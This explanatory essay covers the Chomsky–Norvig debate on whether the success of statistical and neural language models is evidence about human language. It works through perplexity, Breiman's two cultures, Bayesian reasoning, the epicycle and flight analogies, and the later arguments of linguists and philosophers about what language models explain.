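# Whether engineering success counts as scientific evidence, and how to understand large learned models

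## The exchange between Chomsky and Norvig, and the terms it turns on

The Chomsky–Norvig debate is about whether a computer system that handles language well is evidence of anything about language itself. It began in May 2011, when the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised a certain use of statistics in the study of the mind at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, answered him in a long essay. Chomsky had founded generative linguistics, which explains language by a partly innate mental system of rules or operations. Norvig had spent about fourteen years trying to build language systems out of logical rules before he gave up and switched to probabilities.

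Engineering success means that a built system does its task well, whether or not it works as nature does. A scientific model is a representation that people use to predict or explain a real system, which in this debate is usually a human ability. For example, a speech recogniser that types out what people say is an engineering success, but it may or may not also be a model of how people hear. Most of the dispute is about how much such success should count as evidence that it is.

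### What Chomsky said

Steven Pinker, the psychologist moderating the symposium's opening panel, asked Chomsky and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky whether artificial intelligence and cognitive science were right to turn towards probabilities learned from enormous amounts of experience. On a common account, both fields had made this turn, while the classic work, including generative grammar, had made little use of such probabilities. Chomsky answered, but time ran out before Minsky could.

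In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig quotes the main part of Chomsky's answer from the transcript. Chomsky said that attempts to apply statistical models to linguistic problems had brought "some successes, but a lot of failures", and that there was now a notion of success "which I think is novel in the history of science". This notion, he said, "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

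Norvig's quotation of Chomsky has an ellipsis after "notion of success". In the full sentence, Chomsky said this notion had developed "in computational cognitive science in recent years", according to MIT's own transcript, InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*. He therefore appears to have been complaining more about people who offer statistical models as accounts of the mind than about engineers who want a better search engine.

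In the same answer, Chomsky imagined someone filming bees swarming, at great length, and running a lot of statistics on the film. He said the result would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, and they wouldn't care, because they are not trying to do that. Someone could also film whatever happens outside an office window and predict what comes next better than the physics department can. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which never happens in nature. Chomsky fully conceded that the statistical approach would predict better, but he denied that science has aimed for this sort of prediction.

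Chomsky approved of statistics combined with a known property of language, but not of statistics "without any concern for the actual structure of language". His example of good work was on finding the words in a stream of speech. Each sound within a word is fairly predictable from the one before, and predictability drops at the end of the word. In 1955 Chomsky had written that one could find word boundaries by looking for these drops, and had assumed this was true. Charles Yang later showed that in English the method mostly finds syllables. But the results get much better with the added constraint that each word has a single peak of stress.

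Mark Liberman, a linguist who had taken Chomsky's courses, pointed out in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* (2011) that Chomsky was conflating two arguments. The first, about the goals of science, is that explanation matters more than prediction. The second, about its methods, is that contrived experiments are better than observing things in their natural state. A reader can accept the first and reject the second, and the history of bee research counts against the second. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, began studying bees after a laboratory scientist wrongly concluded that they were colour-blind. He and his student Martin Lindauer spent years recording what bees did in the open, and Lindauer logged the entire 25-day life of one bee.

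### Five objections and five replies

Norvig sorts Chomsky's position into five objections. The list is Norvig's reconstruction, and Chomsky didn't recite it at MIT, but Liberman, in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011), judged Norvig's reading of Chomsky mostly accurate. The list below gives the objections with Norvig's short replies.

1. *Statistical language models have had engineering success, but that is irrelevant to science.* Norvig grants that engineering success is not the only goal of science. He adds that science and engineering develop together, and that a working system is evidence, though not proof, of a good scientific model.
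2. *Accurate modelling of linguistic facts is butterfly collecting, and only the underlying principles matter.* Science needs facts and theories both, Norvig replies, and for most of its history the slow gathering of facts has been the larger part.
3. *Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight.* Nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, he agrees. One can still study the properties of the whole model.
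4. *Even an accurate simulation works in the wrong way.* People do not choose a word by consulting a table of the words before it; they start from a meaning, build a tree-shaped structure and turn that into a string of words. Norvig gives up the table. He thinks a tree without probabilities fails as well, and that listening shows why: a hearer gets a noisy signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant.
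5. *Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so language must be innate.* The theorem behind this, Gold's of 1967, has in Norvig's view nothing to do with the task a child faces. He accepts that people have some innate capacity for language and says that nobody knows whether it is specific to language.

Norvig's claim about engineering is more modest than it can sound when people repeat it. He calls engineering success "evidence (but not proof) of a scientifically successful model", which means that a working system should raise one's confidence in the model behind it by some amount. He does not say how much, or which part of the system is responsible for the success. He writes that "something is working right", which could refer to the way the system represents a sentence, or to little more than the quantity of text that went in. In the January 2019 copy of the essay, he agreed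 that engineering success is "not the goal or the measure of science". He now says that it is not the *sole* goal, which allows engineering success to be one goal among others.

Norvig answers the objection that these models are incomprehensible by proposing that researchers study a model as a naturalist studies an unfamiliar animal, finding out where it succeeds, where it fails, and how its performance grows with the amount of data. This seems a good way to understand the model, but one might also want to understand the human speaker. Researchers who discover that a model goes wrong on long sentences with two subjects have learned something about the model, but to learn something about people they must also check whether people go wrong on the same sentences, and for the same reason.

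### Models, training and perplexity

A mathematical model is a relation among quantities, such as y = mx + b. Its parameters, here m and b, are the numbers estimated from data, and training is the procedure for estimating them. A language model is trained to assign probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

The simplest language models are built by counting word sequences. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word *want* occurs 927 times, and *to* follows it 608 times, so the model gives *to* a probability of 608/927, or 0.66, after *want*. That probability is one of the model's parameters. The vocabulary of 1,446 words allows about two million pairs, most of which never occur in the data. Builders therefore use smoothing, which takes a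 little probability from the pairs that occur and spreads it over those that don't. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed models of this sort in the 1940s. Norvig calculates that one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that predicts each word from the previous two needs a quadrillion probabilities.

A neural network replaces the table with a long calculation. Each word enters as a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies those numbers by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next word. Training starts with more or less random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Today's large language models are neural networks that are first trained to predict the next word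 in this way. Anyone can look up what a parameter in a table of counts is for, but each parameter in a network plays a small part in a great many predictions, so reading them one by one doesn't explain how the network makes its predictions.

A model could do perfectly on its training text by storing it. To find out whether it has picked up anything more general, researchers test it on held-out data, text that they kept apart from the training. The usual score has two steps. The surprisal of a word is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability in context, and the unit is the bit:

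surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

If a model predicts a four-word text one word at a time and gives the actual words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The total is 9 bits, the mean is 2.25, and the perplexity is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 4.8 equally likely words each time, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

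Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using one previous word lowered this to 170, and using two lowered it to 109. They warn that a lower perplexity usually improves the speech recogniser or translator that uses the model, but is not guaranteed to.

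Perplexity measures almost literally what Chomsky was describing, which is how well a model approximates the data as they come. Computing it on the held-out newspaper text requires no parsing and no knowledge of English grammar. A generative linguist could fairly ask what anyone had learned about English from the fall in perplexity from 962 to 109.

Norvig distinguishes "statistical" from "probabilistic" models with an example from physics. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r². The law is a statistical model in the sense that it is trained, because physicists estimate the constant G from experiments that contain error. But it is not probabilistic, because the masses and the distance determine a single force. A model of a fair die, by contrast, is probabilistic but needs no training to arrive at its probabilities of 1/6. Norvig suspects that Chomsky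 accepts statistical models like Newton's and objects only to those with vast numbers of parameters. He may be right, but the number of parameters may not be all that matters. Before anyone could estimate Newton's single constant, someone had to think of the equation, which states how force depends on mass and distance.

### Prediction and insight

How far can prediction and insight come apart? Two of Norvig's examples help, and they do not both help his side.

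One is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which Norvig checked against a trillion words of English text. The probability that a word in that text contains *ie* is 0.0177, and the probability that it contains *ei* is 0.0046, so the bare rule "I before E" is right in 0.0177/(0.0177 + 0.0046) of cases, which he gives as 0.793. With the exception added, the rule predicts *cei* (0.0005) over *cie* (0.0014) after *c*, and *ie* (0.0163) over *ei* (0.0041) after anything else. Its accuracy is then (0.0005 + 0.0163)/(0.0005 + 0.0163 + 0.0014 + 0.0041), or 0.753. (Norvig's table misprints 0.0163 as 0.163, but his calculation uses the correct figure.) The exception makes the rule less accurate because *cie*, in words like *science*, *society* and *ancient*, is more common than *cei*.

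But Norvig concedes that a bigger table, with the probability of every four-letter sequence, might be ten times as accurate and would still offer no concise insight into how spelling works. He says this insight requires a model that includes phonemes, syllables and the language a word came from. So he agrees with Chomsky that a model can predict very well while explaining very little, but they disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

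The other example concerns the justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they convene. How many handshakes is that, for n justices? Each of the n shakes hands with n − 1 others, and this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is n(n − 1)/2. Alternatively, one can print a table:

| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
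| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Norvig holds that the formula and the table are the same theory, since they give the same answer for every number of justices the court can have. On his view, any preference between them must rest on something else, such as convenience. He then remarks that the formula is certainly more useful if Congress adds a justice, which seems to concede more than he intends. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten justices, while the table stops at nine. A person who has the formula also has the reason for the numbers, and that reason still applies when there are ten justices. Someone on Chomsky's side would say that their argument was always about having this reason.

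### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig took his title from the statistician Leo Breiman, who had described a similar split in his own field ten years earlier. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. The statistician wants to predict the responses and to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture. They assume a fairly simple form for the inside of the box, such as a straight-line relation plus noise, and use data to estimate its parameters. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, belonged to the algorithmic modelling culture. They treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on held-out cases, however complicated. Norvig thinks this second culture is what Chomsky really dislikes.

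Breiman complained that his colleagues drew conclusions about the model and not about nature, and that these conclusions could be wrong if the model fitted badly. His best illustration uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method of the first culture, reduced the error to 17.4%, and its coefficients pointed to variables 7 and 11 as the important ones. Using those two alone raised the error to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomly varied decision trees, had an error of 12.3%. Because no one can interpret a random forest by reading it, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Variables 12 and 17 had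 the largest effect, and either of them alone gave an error of 14.3%.

This is what Norvig proposed a decade later for understanding large models, done on a small scale. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". But in the same paper, Breiman also warned about the second step. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well but each gave a different picture of the data.

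The criticism that bears most on language came from David Cox, one of the statisticians who commented on Breiman's paper. Cox wrote that one often wants a prediction for conditions quite unlike those that produced the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, made the same point twenty years later. Scoring a model on held-out data assumes that the new cases scientists care about are statistically equivalent to the old ones. He thought this assumption was fine for much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where the results that last are those that hold up across varied situations. Testing a language model on held-out newspaper articles, for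 example, only measures how well it does on more newspaper articles. Chomsky's frictionless plane raises the same problem, since no amount of film shot from an office window would show one.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky is also unimpressed by low perplexity because of a distinction older than any of these systems. Generative linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who begins with "the keys" and ends with "is on the table" still knows how English works. People also know things about their language that they never have occasion to use. Norvig explains Chomsky's early case against word tables with sentences like "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". With fifty *evers*, the verb must still be *fiddles*, not *fiddle*. Any speaker can choose the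 right form, though a record of actual speech would hardly contain an example. A table that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words cannot do so once there are enough *evers* to push *she* out of range. Norvig accepts this argument but says that it defeats only that one kind of probabilistic model.

Norvig is less fair to the distinction between competence and performance. In his telling, Chomsky declares performance data "off limits to linguistics" and cares only for competence, "what he imagines that they should do". But competence is a claim about what is in speakers' heads, not about how they ought to talk. In the passage Norvig quotes from *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky allows that the observed use of language "may provide evidence", but denies that it can be the subject matter of linguistics. On that view, the text a language model learns to predict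 is indirect evidence of speakers' competence.

Norvig answers that he can't imagine Laplace saying such a thing about observations of the planets. His better argument concerns sentences that native speakers are unsure about. Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb that takes no object, yet "It quaked her bowels" appears in real English. A grammar that sorts sentences into good and bad must either exclude this example or accept many others like it, while a probabilistic grammar can treat it as rare. A generative linguist can attribute speakers' uncertainty to performance and keep the underlying grammar sharp, but Norvig thinks the grammar itself is a matter of degree.

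## Arguments over whether success supports a theory

Norvig called engineering success evidence but did not say how strong it was. Probability theory offers a way to ask. Let M be the hypothesis that people handle language in roughly the way that some working system does, and let S be the observation that the system works well. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M for someone who has learned S:

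P(M | S) = P(M) × P(S | M) / [P(M) × P(S | M) + P(not M) × P(S | not M)]

Suppose one person starts by giving M a probability of 0.2, and thinks the system had a 0.9 chance of working well if M is true and a 0.6 chance if M is false. The success raises M to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. Another person starts with the same numbers, except that they think a system unlike people had only a 0.1 chance of working well. For this person, M rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The ratio of the two chances, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 1.5 for the first person and 9 for the second. If it were 1, the success would not change the probability of M.

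So Norvig's claim is true if success is even slightly more likely when the model is right than when it is wrong. Someone on Chomsky's side could accept that and still raise their probability that the model is right only from 0.20 to 0.27. The disagreement is about P(S | not M), the chance that a system could handle language well while working quite differently from a person. Until recently only people handled language well, so there is no long record to estimate this probability from, and most of the arguments in this debate are attempts to show that it is high or that it is low.

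### Successful theories that turned out false

Philosophers of science have a much older version of this dispute, about theories instead of machines. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that it would be a miracle for our best theories to predict so well if nothing like their electrons and genes existed. In the terms above, he thought a badly false theory had almost no chance of lasting success. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of once-successful theories that hardly anyone now believes, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory that heat is a fluid, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. If the list is long enough, it is no longer surprising for a false theory to succeed.

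Putnam's defenders answered that only novel predictions should count. But at least one theory on the list made a striking one. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. Siméon Poisson derived this prediction to discredit the theory, but François Arago tested it and saw the spot. Fresnel's theory also required an ether that does not exist. Many philosophers have since settled for a weaker view, that success supports whichever parts of a theory produced it. In Fresnel's case, that would be the mathematics of waves, which physicists kept after they abandoned the ether.

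Norvig's "something is working right" is close to this weaker view. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt apply a version of it to language models. They focus on what they call modal structure, which covers what could or would happen in a system as well as what has happened. A model can capture some of this structure without containing any mechanism. For example, Newton's law predicts Mercury's orbit almost exactly without explaining how gravity gets from the Sun to the planet. Ladyman and Nefdt write that successful prediction does not imply that a model has its target's modal structure right, though realists take persistent success as a sign that it does.

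Applying Putnam's argument to engineering adds a difficulty. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen remarked in 1980 that the success of current theories is no more surprising than the fitness of living animals, because the failures did not survive. His point applies even better to machines. Companies kept the language systems that worked and dropped those that didn't, and hardly any companies tried to make them work the way people do. If a design quite unlike the human one can handle language, a large industry looking for anything that works has a good chance of finding it.

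### Ptolemy's epicycles

Critics of language models often compare them to Ptolemy's astronomy. In that system the Earth stands still, and each planet rides on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. An astronomer who finds an error can always add another circle. In modern notation, n circular motions put the planet at

z(t) = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + … + cₙe^(iωₙt)

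where each c is a complex number that fixes the size and starting point of a circle, and each ω is its speed. With enough circles this sum comes as close as one likes to more or less any path, however silly. The fact that circles can fit the path of Mars therefore reveals nothing about Mars.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz defend generative linguistics. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that the three liken language models to Ptolemy's system, because both predict accurately and neither explains. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, describe a sharper version of the comparison, citing Rawski and Baumont among others. According to this argument, neural networks can approximate almost any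 pattern, so they would have succeeded whatever language was like. Their success is therefore uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.

But a model that can represent a pattern may still fail to find it from limited data. A ninth-degree polynomial can be made to fit any ten measurements, but one chosen only because it fits those ten usually predicts an eleventh badly. Whether a learner predicts the eleventh well depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. The critics are right that a large network's fit to its training text is uninformative, but its success on new text needs an explanation other than its capacity.

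Futrell and Mahowald argue that many people, including experts on learning, had confused capacity with bias. The traditional view was that a learner must choose from a small set of hypotheses, or it will memorise its data and generalise badly. Experiments with deep networks in the late 2010s contradicted this. As a network grows, its error on held-out data first falls and then rises, as the traditional view predicts, but the error falls again past the size at which the network can store its whole training set. This pattern is called double descent. The usual explanation is that large networks have a soft preference for simple functions, so training tends to avoid the bad solutions even though they are still available.

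Kodner and colleagues describe an experiment that weakens the epicycle comparison. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted two rules equally well, one based on nested structure and the other on linear order. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, inferred the nested rule, as did recurrent networks with an attention mechanism. Recurrent networks without attention and convolutional networks inferred the linear one. Kodner and colleagues use this result to argue that networks are not blank slates, writing, "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." They add a result from learning theory that no learner can learn every computable pattern from arbitrary examples with feasible amounts of time and data. Both points seem correct. But adding circles works for any planet, whereas these networks inferred different rules from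 the same data, so it was not guaranteed that any given network would generalise correctly. The remaining objection is that nobody can yet state the bias responsible, and until someone does, the networks do not offer much of an explanation.

This reply has a limit. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that the best geocentric models got the motions of the heavenly bodies right to several significant figures, which means that they predicted new positions as well as fitting old ones. Testing them on held-out data of the same kind would not have revealed that Ptolemy's arrangement was wrong. That took a different kind of observation, because an observation only helps to choose between accounts that disagree about it. Kepler's model, with Venus inside the Earth's orbit, implies that Venus should go through a full set of phases like the Moon, while Ptolemy's keeps Venus always between the Earth and the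 Sun, where it could never look full. Galileo saw the full set of phases through his telescope, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. The phases could not decide between Kepler's model and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, because both predict the same phases.

### Do hard problems force similar solutions?

Suppose language models really have learned something about English. It might still be true that they learned it, and use it, in a way that has nothing to do with people. Futrell and Mahowald think this is unlikely, and rely on what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle: the harder the problem, the fewer the ways of solving it. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and programmers have invented scores of methods for doing it. Seeing is hard, because a visual system must be fast and reliable and must recognise an object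 in any light, all at once. Each requirement eliminates some designs. If a thousand designs could do a job and each new requirement removed nine-tenths of those left, three requirements would leave one. (These numbers are invented, and real requirements are not so neatly independent.)

The strongest support for the principle comes from vision. Networks that engineers trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. The visual systems of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved separately from those of primates but share core features with them. Futrell and Mahowald think language is also hard in this way, because anything that learns and uses it has to store a vocabulary and handle new sentences, and do so quickly. They therefore expect "some degree of commonality" between the solutions in brains and those in transformers. If they are right,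 P(S | not M) is low.

The linguist Philip Resnik disagrees, and his objection relies on a distinction drawn by the vision scientist David Marr. In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the problem and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Resnik's example, the Fibonacci numbers, shows that two systems can match at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. One program starts from the bottom and keeps track of the latest pair, reaching the thirtieth number in 29 additions. Another follows the definition literally, calling itself twice for each number until it gets down to the first two, and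 makes about 2.7 million calls. Both programs always give the same answers, so a machine's success at producing the numbers could not show which program it was running, although its running time could.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, argues that language models fall short at each level. At the implementation level, nobody seriously claims a match, since modern networks come from a decision to stop copying biology and optimise performance. At the computational level, he is suspicious of any single elegant account, including Chomsky's, because evolution patches together old parts rather than redesigning from scratch. The main dispute is at the algorithmic level, where Futrell and Mahowald's argument depends on convergence. Resnik replies that language is hard because it breaks up into very different subproblems, not because one problem has many competing constraints. He adds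 that similar problems in nature often have different solutions. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. Medical researchers rely on known mechanisms when they choose an animal to stand in for people. They study influenza in ferrets because ferrets' lungs work like ours, and tumours in mice because mice share the relevant genes.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who land on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they have read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik sees no reason to expect those brains to work by the same mechanisms as human ones. He thinks many people do expect this of language models, based on what he calls the "argument from amazingness".

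In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say they do not share the intuition that alien brains would have nothing to teach us. They also cite psycholinguistic evidence that people process sound, grammar and meaning together more than the talk of subproblems suggests. They respond to the shark example by imagining dolphin scientists who study how dolphins catch prey. If these scientists could easily examine a group of sharks, they would learn which of their assumptions about catching prey were necessary, and whether a more abstract description covered both animals.

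This is a good defence of studying language models, but not of convergence. The dolphin scientists learn from the sharks partly because the sharks do it differently, as Resnik said. Futrell and Mahowald seem to accept this when they write that convergence being possible in theory does not mean it happens.

The convergence argument also requires the two systems to have solved the same hard problem, but children and language models learn under different constraints. A child hears at most about ten million words a year, according to Kodner and colleagues, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from 300 billion word-pieces. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a listener has to keep up with speech using a small working memory. If requirements eliminate designs, a system that never faced these requirements could have kept a design they would have eliminated. So the contravariance principle,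 even if true, would support a resemblance only where the requirements overlap. It also implies that a model trained under more childlike conditions would be better evidence about children than a larger model trained on the whole internet.

### Flight, and what makes an explanation best

Kodner and colleagues say that we can learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we can about bird flight from aeroplanes. The linguist Roni Katzir makes the same comparison in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), where he writes that learning how people work from an engineering tool would be like finding that a new drone had accidentally solved an open problem in bird flight. In the slides for a later lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), he compares the "LLM theory" of thinking to a "biplane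 theory" of flying, which nobody would accept as ornithology even though biplanes fly.

The analogy between aeroplanes and birds is a good argument against inferring a natural mechanism from a machine's success, but a weaker argument for ignoring the machine. Before there were aeroplanes, someone might have held that nothing heavier than air could fly without flapping, and a biplane disproves that. Birds and biplanes also stay up by the same physics of lift, so ornithologists who wanted to know why wings have the shape they do would be foolish not to look at aerodynamics.

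Katzir has a more precise reason for rejecting the LLM theory. He holds that science looks for the best explanation of its data, and gives one statement of what "best" means, using lengths in bits:

choose the hypothesis H that minimises |H| + |D : H|

Here |H| is the length of the shortest statement of the hypothesis, and |D : H| is the length of the data when encoded with the help of H. A good theory is short and makes the encoded data short. In an invented example, one grammar takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves 9,000 bits of data to encode, while another takes 8,000 bits and leaves 4,000. The second grammar predicts better, but the first is the better theory by this criterion because its total is 10,000 bits rather than 12,000. The criterion also separates Norvig's handshake formula from his table, because the table grows as more justices join the court while the formula stays the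 same length.

For a language model, the second term is its total surprisal on a text, which is the number of bits it takes to encode the text with the model. Katzir objects that training a language model minimises |D : H| and ignores |H|, whereas a scientist tries to keep both small. He illustrates this with strings like *aabbbccddd*, *abbcdd* and *aaaabccccd*, which have as many *c*s as *a*s and as many *d*s as *b*s. When he asked GPT-4 for more examples in April 2023, it described a different pattern and gave wrong examples. That result is old, and Katzir says that his points do not depend on how one model handles one example. His argument about training is more interesting, but the evidence on double descent complicates it. If large networks have a built-in preference for simple functions, then something like |H| affects what they learn even though it isn't in the training objective.

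GPT-3 is a terrible theory if a theory must save more bits in describing the data than it takes to write down. Its 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits, or more than nine bits for every word-piece it was trained on. Jurafsky and Martin's model with two words of context had a perplexity of 109 on its newspaper text, so it needed only about 6.8 bits per word, and even perfect predictions could save no more than that.

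But one could instead count the code that trains the network. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, argue that the computer code is the theory. The code runs to thousands of lines, which is tiny next to the parameters. The encoded length of the data would then be the total surprisal as the network learns from scratch, and it is far from obvious that any rival grammar could do better on real text. So Katzir's criterion gives opposite results depending on whether the hypothesis is the trained network or the procedure that trains it. Only the trained network could serve as a theory of what an adult speaker knows. The training procedure would have to be a theory of how speakers come to know it, but people and networks learn from very different amounts of text.

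### Replace, ignore or use

Linguists have drawn three conclusions from the success of language models. The boldest is that the models should replace generative theory. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues for this view in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He holds that the rise of these models undermines virtually every strong claim generative linguists have made for innateness, and that the models are genuine theories of language, with representations of grammar and meaning.

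Ambridge and Blything offer a test case from English grammar. English speakers say both *The ball rolled* and *Someone rolled the ball*, but only *The man laughed*, not *Someone laughed the man*. Traditional accounts explain this in words, and either make no exact predictions or need extra assumptions to make them. The predictions of one of OpenAI's models had correlations of around 0.9 with people's ratings of such sentences. Ambridge and Blything answer the question of where the theory is by saying that "the model is the theory".

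This is a real achievement, and generative linguists ought to want a theory that predicts as well. But Müller (2025) has a good reply in *Large Language Models*, even though he thinks other evidence had already refuted Chomsky's transformations and innate principles. Suppose engineers built a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would predict that person's ratings at least as well as any language model. Müller says it would be a masterpiece of engineering but not a theory, since linguists would have to study it from the outside, just as they study people. He similarly argues that we know what a language model's code does, but that this does not tell us what the trained network does.

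Some linguists, at the other extreme, think the models have nothing to offer. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them "useless for linguistics". On their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds nested structures of thought, which people only sometimes turn into words. Language models calculate probabilities over the words, as Andrey Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse. They need enormous amounts of text, go through none of the stages that children do, and, Bolhuis and colleagues say, learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Danny Fox and Katzir come to a similar conclusion. In a passage that Müller quotes, they say that the LLM theory cannot derive, for example, the distinction between competence and performance, or between a correct sentence and a likely one,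 and so "cannot be considered a scientific theory at all".

Müller thinks this last step fails. Many linguists who work on usage reject the distinction between competence and performance, yet they still have theories, even if those theories may be bad. Bolhuis and colleagues also infer too quickly what a model can represent from how it learns. Futrell and Mahowald call this general pattern the "String Statistics Strawman". People learn language from sound waves, and nobody infers that they can only represent sound waves. Probabilities are also compatible with nested structure. Linguists have long used grammars in which each rule, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", has a probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has learned nested structure.

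The evidence about children is more serious because it concerns how the models differ from people and does not depend on what kind of thing the models are. If it holds up, it is strong evidence against M, but the models could still be useful. Resnik also doubts M, but thinks language models can, with some caveats, estimate how predictable a word is to a reader, for theories of reading that need such estimates.

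Futrell and Mahowald defend the middle position, that the models inform linguistics without replacing it. They call linguistic theory the best available characterisation of human linguistic competence, and say that researchers who look inside a language model need its concepts to describe what they find. Some commentators did not believe them, and Rawski and Heinz called their centrism an illusion. The suspicion has some basis, since Futrell and Mahowald do think that success favours one tradition over the other. Someone in the 1980s who believed that networks could learn language from patterns of use could look at today's models and say, "I knew it could work!", whereas a generative linguist could not. This is the likelihood ratio again, now applied to two research traditions. The argument is limited because, as they acknowledge, a network might have succeeded by discovering the structures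 that generative linguists proposed.

Ladyman and Nefdt also belong in the middle, for a different reason. Scientists often keep several incompatible models of one thing because each suits a different purpose, and the two philosophers see no reason why language should need just one. In their view, language models are good models of certain aspects of language even if they do not reveal its mechanisms. In a commentary printed with the journal version of the target article (Futrell and Mahowald 2026), Ladyman and Nefdt asked whether the patterns that the models pick up are in what people say and write or in their minds, but left the question open. The same distinction separates predicting text from explaining speakers, and calling language models "models of language" obscures it, because "language" can mean either what people produce or what is in their minds.

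### How-possibly and how-actually

Suzuki and Sugawara think the parties use different notions of explanation. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, and how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that does bring it about.

Their main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and gave each counter a mild preference, such as wanting at least a third of its neighbours to be of its own kind. A counter with eight neighbours is then content if three of them match it, even though it is in the minority. Discontented counters move. After enough moves, the grid separates into blocks of a single kind, though no counter needed that to be content. Schelling did not try to show that his grid resembled any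 actual city, and the model is no evidence that mild preferences caused segregation in Chicago, where the real causes might have been laws, banks or violent neighbours. But many people had believed that segregation *must* come from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination, and the model gave them a reason to be less sure.

Language models can also refute claims about what is necessary. Generative linguists have often held that children could not learn certain parts of grammar without innate constraints specific to language. A network that learned those parts without the constraints would be a counterexample, even if it barely resembled a child. If a task is impossible without some constraint, a system without it has no chance of succeeding, so one clear success refutes the claim. Success is much weaker evidence for M, because an inhuman system always had some chance of working.

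On this analysis, Piantadosi and Bolhuis et al. make opposite mistakes. Piantadosi treats a demonstration that language can be learned in a certain way as if it showed that people learn it that way. Bolhuis et al. see that the models are not how-actually explanations and conclude that they explain nothing. Suzuki and Sugawara think Futrell and Mahowald are heading in the right direction, but object to their calling language models a "proof of concept" for usage-based theories without saying what this proves. The proof of concept could be at most a how-possibly explanation.

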